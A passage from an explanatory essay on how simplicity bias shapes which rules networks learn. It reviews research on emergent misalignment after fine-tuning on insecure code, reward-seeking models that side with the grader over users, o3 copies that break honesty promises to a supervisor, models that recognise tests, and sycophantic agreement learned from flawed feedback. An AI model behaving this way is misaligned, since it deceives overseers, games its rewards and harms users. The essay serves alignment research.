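The same paper tests this formula on pictures of handwritten digits. A network has to decide whether each digit is 5 or more, and ought to use the digit's shape. The team added two other clues, colour and, in some experiments, a watermark. They divided the pictures between two environments. In the first, digits labelled "5 or more" were red and the rest were green, and in the second the colours were swapped. The watermark was a pattern of 32 black or white pixels at the right-hand edge of each picture.

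In the first scenario, there were no watermarks and three quarters of the pictures came from the first environment, so colour alone gave the right label 75 percent of the time, while shape always did. A rule that uses only colour needs about 0.81 more bits to encode each label than the shape rule does. If the shape rule takes 8,100 bits more to describe, an ideal learner switches to it at about 10,000 pictures. More data helps in this scenario because the bits saved on labels eventually exceed the extra bits needed to describe the shape rule.

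In the second scenario, the two environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless. The team also reversed 15 percent of the labels, so shape was right at most 85 percent of the time. Each environment had its own set of 50 watermarks. A network that memorized all 100 could identify each picture's environment and then read the label from the colour without error. This rule is more complex than the shape rule and predicts better in training, but it fails on pictures with unfamiliar watermarks. The networks relied on shape most at intermediate dataset sizes. More data than that did harm because the networks switched to the watermark rule.

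To measure the length of each rule, the team shuffled every clue except one in the training data, trained networks on it, and calculated the prequential estimate. A rule is simple by this measure if a network needs few examples to learn it. To find the actual switch, they shuffled one clue at a time in the test pictures and recorded how far accuracy fell. The switch is the dataset size at which shuffling the second clue starts to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the first. Across settings with different amounts of noise and different numbers of watermarks, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976.

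This is the most direct evidence available that simplicity affects which of several rules a network follows, because the team measured simplicity and predicted the result from it. But they measured it by training the same kind of network on one clue at a time. The study therefore shows that the speed at which networks learn each clue alone predicts which clue they follow when both are available. A rule that networks learn quickly may not have the shortest program. The networks had only two hidden layers of 256 units. They also moved gradually from one clue to the other, whereas the ideal learner switches at once.

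*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) finds a similar trade-off in reinforcement learning, using the local learning coefficient to measure complexity. As an agent learned to act in a small grid world, its regret (the reward it lost compared with the best policy) fell in sudden steps, and the coefficient rose at the same moments. The agent went from simple policies that lost a lot of reward to complex ones that lost little. The researchers measured complexity here too, but only in a toy environment.

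### When two goals fit equally well

If two rules predict the training data equally well, the denominator is zero and the switch never happens. Suppose Ben's goal of wet soil takes 10 fewer bits to describe than Anna's goal of healthy plants. Its total is 10 bits shorter after a hundred dry days and still 10 bits shorter after a million. An ideal learner then chooses between the goals by description length alone.

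A few examples that distinguish the goals can change this. Suppose the intended goal takes 50 more bits to describe than the wrong one, but each rainy day takes 5 more bits to encode under the wrong goal. The learner then switches to the intended goal after ten rainy days, when the extra bits add up to 50. That takes 10,000 days on average if one day in 1,000 is rainy, and 100 days if one in ten is. In this calculation, the switch depends on the number of distinguishing examples, not their share of the data.

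The calculation leaves out a third possibility, a patched version of the wrong goal. A goal like "wet soil, but never water in the rain" might take only 20 bits more than wet soil alone. It would fit the rainy days as well as the intended goal does and be 30 bits shorter. Developers would then need other kinds of examples, such as a plant that rots in damp soil during a drought.

In the best-known experiment on such a tie, which Hubinger mentions, an agent learned to run to the right instead of to a coin. Langosco and colleagues published it in 2022, using a video game called CoinRun. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a case of the right behaviour for the wrong reasons. Running right and going to the coin earned the same reward in training, because the coin was at the right-hand end of the level. Levels with the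 coin somewhere else would have separated the two policies, but more levels of the same kind could not have.

People often cite CoinRun as a case of simplicity bias, but they infer this from the result. Running right does seem simpler, because the agent doesn't have to recognise the coin. However, an agent that moves at random may also discover the benefit of running right before it discovers what the coin is for, which would produce the same behaviour without any simplicity bias.

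Classifiers can fail in the same way. Højmark and colleagues mention one that was meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays but learned to recognise which hospital took them. Later work has moved from games and images to language models, where the competing rules are harder to list.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In emergent misalignment, developers fine-tune a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, and the model then misbehaves on unrelated subjects. In the standard example, a model fine-tuned to write code with security flaws may also give harmful answers to ordinary questions. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that this outcome was highly unexpected to experts surveyed before the first results appeared.

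*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* also presents cleaner examples of the effect. In earlier work, only 67 percent of the fine-tuned models' answers were coherent, so some of the apparent misalignment might have been confusion. New datasets of narrowly harmful examples raised the share of coherent answers to 99 percent. The effect appeared in three families of models and in models with as few as 500 million weights, compared with 32 billion before. A single rank-one adapter was enough to cause it. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced it in a 14-billion-weight model with rank-one adapters on just nine of its layers.

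Simplicity could explain why the misbehaviour spreads. A pretrained model already has a concept of harmful behaviour, because its training text contains so much about it. The bad examples fit the broad rule "be harmful" and the narrow rule "be harmful when someone asks for code" equally well, but the narrow rule adds a condition. If that condition takes 15 bits to state, a standard simplicity prior favours the broad rule by about 33,000 to one, and further examples of bad code don't change the odds.

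This explanation also predicts a remedy, which is to include good answers to other questions in the fine-tuning data. Encoding those answers under the broad rule takes extra bits, so with enough of them an ideal learner switches to the narrow rule. However, the explanation assumes that the broad rule is shorter to begin with. A model might represent "write insecure code" as a single habit unrelated to harm in general, and then the narrow rule could be shorter.

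The adapter results show that a small update can produce the broad change, but not whether the broad or the narrow change needs the shorter update. A rank-one adapter still contains thousands of numbers, and the narrow change might fit in an even smaller update. A fair test would measure the shortest update that produces each behaviour at the same training loss.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues come closer to such a comparison in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). They looked for a fine-tuned model that fits the narrow data just as well without becoming broadly misaligned. They tried 29 schedules for changing the size of the training steps over time, all on one model and one subject, and none combined an equal or lower training loss with better behaviour elsewhere. This fits the idea that gradient descent has difficulty finding the narrow solution. But it is weak evidence about simplicity,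 because different schedules may lead to similar solutions and training loss doesn't measure description length.

Zhang and colleagues also found evidence suggesting that the outcome depends on what the model knew beforehand. They recorded a model's internal activity on the test questions before any narrow fine-tuning, and used the recordings to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterward. If a model's existing concepts determine how its new behaviour spreads, then the relevant length is the one conditional on the pretrained model.

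Some researchers doubt that the effect is as stable as it first seemed. In the experiments of *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a small number of good examples appeared to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but the cure depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning the same, they could make models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. So a model can respond to a superficial difference between good and bad examples that researchers haven't noticed, much as the digit networks responded to colour.

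The effect is also difficult to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the measured misalignment of identical answers changed substantially with the choice of judge and threshold. The usual score also mixes misalignment with a general loss of ability. The paper therefore tracks eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and compares each harmful dataset with a similar harmless one. It says that explanations for why narrow data have such broad effects remain contested.

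Good behaviour can spread in the same way. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train models on realistic situations that called for beneficial traits, and found improvements on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, including in areas outside the training. The improvements persisted when testers tried to undermine them. If a preference for broad rules explains emergent misalignment, it could also explain this result, and developers could use that preference to spread good behaviour. But the tests measure behaviour, so the role of simplicity is again an inference.

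### Networks that follow the grader

Reinforcement learning on language models introduces a rival goal that no training example is certain to reveal. During training, an automated process called the grader scores the model's outputs. Højmark and colleagues call a model a reward-seeker to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A gardener who works for the inspector's mark is a reward-seeker, and does exactly what Anna does as long as the inspector gives high marks for healthy plants.

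The CoinRun remedy of adding unusual situations to training may fail against a reward-seeking model, because the model will try to work out what the grader rewards in those situations too. If it guesses correctly, it gets full reward, and training has nothing to correct. The two goals earn equal reward as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

Højmark and colleagues separate the goals by changing what a model believes instead of changing its situation. They generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, set in a fictional world. In one version of this world, the grader rewards one programming style and users prefer another. A second version reverses these preferences. They fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of documents, then give both copies the same programming tasks. If each copy uses the style it believes the grader rewards, the model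 follows the grader's preferences over the users'. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, never how AI models behave, so the model can't copy an example.

The two preferences must conflict for the experiment to work. In early trials the team described only one party's wishes at a time, and models tended to infer that the other parties wanted the same thing. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a programming style after reading that European law required it, reasoning that the leadership would support the law.

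To check the method, the team trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please the users and a third to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified whom each version was trying to please.

They then applied it to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model has promised a supervisor that it will be honest, and it can complete the work only by breaking that promise.

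| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 percent | 24 percent | About 2 |
| Late in training | 87 percent | 9 percent | About 68 |

The last column is the ratio of the odds of breaking the promise under the two beliefs. For the late copy, the odds are 87 to 13 under one belief and 9 to 91 under the other, so the ratio is about 68.

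The same trend appeared in programming style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. As training went on, the models sided more with the grader against users and developers, while their choices between users, developers and European law changed comparatively little. Training gpt-oss-120b specifically to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen this tendency, though Højmark and colleagues discuss some limits. The method works less well when a model doesn't recall the fictional facts during a task, and recall was low in some environments. A few models recognised the set-up as a test and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted. For the early copy of o3, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its usual rate, probably because they drew attention to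 honesty.

The test also can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that, like Carl, wants the grader's approval as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour, not description length. Their proposed reason for the trend, that tracking the grader's preferences earns high scores in many different environments, doesn't involve simplicity.

### Why varied training may favour general strategies

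*Physics of RL* models this reason mathematically. In each environment, an agent either reasons about how to get reward or relies on a local skill, a way of succeeding without thinking about reward. Training increases the use of whichever approach gets more reward, and the agent gets better at an approach the more it uses it. Practice in one environment also improves the agent's performance in similar ones.

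With a single environment, reward-seeking wins only if it starts out more successful or improves faster. With many environments, it can gain from practice in all of them, while a local skill that doesn't transfer gains from only one. In the model, reward-seeking therefore comes to dominate once training is varied enough. If it starts out rarer, it still comes to dominate but needs more variety to do so. Simulations in which the environments differed gave the same result, as long as reward-seeking was more successful on average and transferred at least as well as the local skills.

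The model assumes that getting better at a task by one approach doesn't help with the other, and that every attempt uses only one approach. The post calls these assumptions strong and unrealistic and proposes testing them on small language models. It reports no experiments on trained networks and doesn't measure simplicity.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, addresses the more general question of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It presents a framework for measuring the training pressures behind these changes and tests it on trained models. Developers who know which pressures make misaligned traits more common could address the cause directly. The framework explains how often a trait occurs, but not how many bits it takes to describe the trait.

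A commenter on *Physics of RL* suggested adding a penalty for each skill, which would turn the argument into one about simplicity. Suppose each environment needs its own local skill of 1,000 bits, while a general strategy takes 50,000 bits plus 100 for each environment. With 10 environments, the local skills take 10,000 bits and the general strategy takes 51,000. The general strategy becomes shorter at 56 environments, and with 1,000 environments it takes 150,000 bits while the local skills take a million.

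But this calculation doesn't favour reward-seeking over good intentions. Dora, who wants to do whatever the household wants, also uses the same strategy in every environment. If working out what the developers want takes as many bits as working out what the grader rewards, a variety of environments favours both goals equally over a collection of habits. The choice between the two then depends on the length of each pointer and on how often the grader's scores differ from the developers' wishes, since each difference counts against Dora.

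Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a related argument about Carl but reports no measurements. It describes reward-seeking as one of a family of simple motivations that perform as well as possible in training because their aims are close to what training selects for. Carl's goal is further from that, so he needs an extra step of reasoning to see that good behaviour serves it. The essay concludes that these simple motivations are a serious rival to Carl's, though not certain to arise.

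### Whether simplicity can correct faulty feedback

Developers' feedback always contains mistakes, but a preference for simplicity might lead a network to ignore them. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) conjecture in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that a pretrained model may already have such good concepts of the intended behaviour that adopting it is the simplest way to fit nearly correct feedback. The model would then behave better than the feedback trained it to.

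The switching formula shows when this could work. Suppose raters give the wrong verdict at random in 10 percent of cases. Under the intended rule, encoding these errors takes about 0.47 bits per verdict. Because the errors follow no pattern, listing them in the model takes at least as many bits as it saves. An ideal learner therefore never learns the errors, however much data it gets.

Suppose that the raters are wrong in 5 percent of cases, always because the user sounded confident. A learner that follows the intended rule and treats the errors as random needs about 0.29 extra bits per verdict to encode them. If the rule "agree with confident users" takes 200 extra bits to describe, including it shortens the total description after about 700 verdicts. If the pattern in the errors took 10,000 bits to describe, this would take about 35,000 verdicts. Simplicity therefore protects against a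 systematic error only until there are enough data to justify describing it. The digit networks that eventually memorized the watermarks are an example.

Pretraining can change both lengths. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* suggests that a pretrained network has already learned part of the description of a complex but reliable rule, and so needs fewer examples to adopt it. The same must be true of unwanted rules. A model trained on a great deal of human conversation will already have learned how flattery works, so the rule about confident users may need very little additional description.

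The main evidence for the hopeful view comes from experiments on weak-to-strong generalization, which Burns and colleagues published in 2023. They trained a strong model on a weaker model's answers and found that the student could correct some of its teacher's errors, although it never saw the true answers. According to Harris and colleagues, the student improved further if it first trained on unlabelled material related to the task. They interpret this as support for their conjecture, since the extra material could make the relevant concept more prominent and the correct rule shorter to specify. That is plausible, but the extra training may have improved the student in some other way. Their interpretation relies on the student's performance, not on a measurement of either rule's length. The student also kept some of the teacher's errors, as we would expect from the calculation if those errors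 were systematic.

Harris and colleagues propose a way to deal with systematic errors in feedback. During training, they label each example with a description of the evaluator that gave the feedback, including the evaluator's bias. When they use the model, they give it a label for an ideal evaluator, which did not appear in training. If the model has learned how feedback depends on the evaluator, it may be able to predict what a better evaluator would want.

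In their first experiment, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model on political articles with a progressive or conservative slant. Another AI model judged whether its responses treated opposing views evenly. Before fine-tuning, 82.0 percent did. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 49.8 percent. Training with correct labels and testing with the label "UNBIASED" gave 64.8 percent. Randomly assigned labels gave 49.4 percent, so the improvement didn't come merely from the extra words in the prompt. The judge was from the same model family as the model that wrote the training articles, and Harris and colleagues treat the figures as showing only the direction of the effect.

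In the second experiment, a 7-billion-weight model had to accept or reject a user's answer to a one-digit addition. It earned 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and s for accepting one, where s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. If s is spread evenly over that range, accepting a wrong answer earns 1 on average, the same as rejecting it, so always agreeing earns as much as checking the sum and is a far simpler rule. Without labels, the model wrongly agreed in 47.9 percent of cases and was right in only 51.5 percent. The model already agreed with nearly everything before training, so simplicity may not be the reason.

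The labels break this tie because they indicate whether s is high or low. Checking the sum earns more when s is below 1, and agreeing earns more when it is above 1. When Harris and colleagues tested the model with a label for an evaluator who gives no credit for false agreement, it wrongly agreed in 21.6 percent of cases on average across nine training runs, and its accuracy rose to 73.8 percent. In six of the runs the model learned to follow the label, but in the other three, which differed only in the random seed, it went on agreeing with the user.
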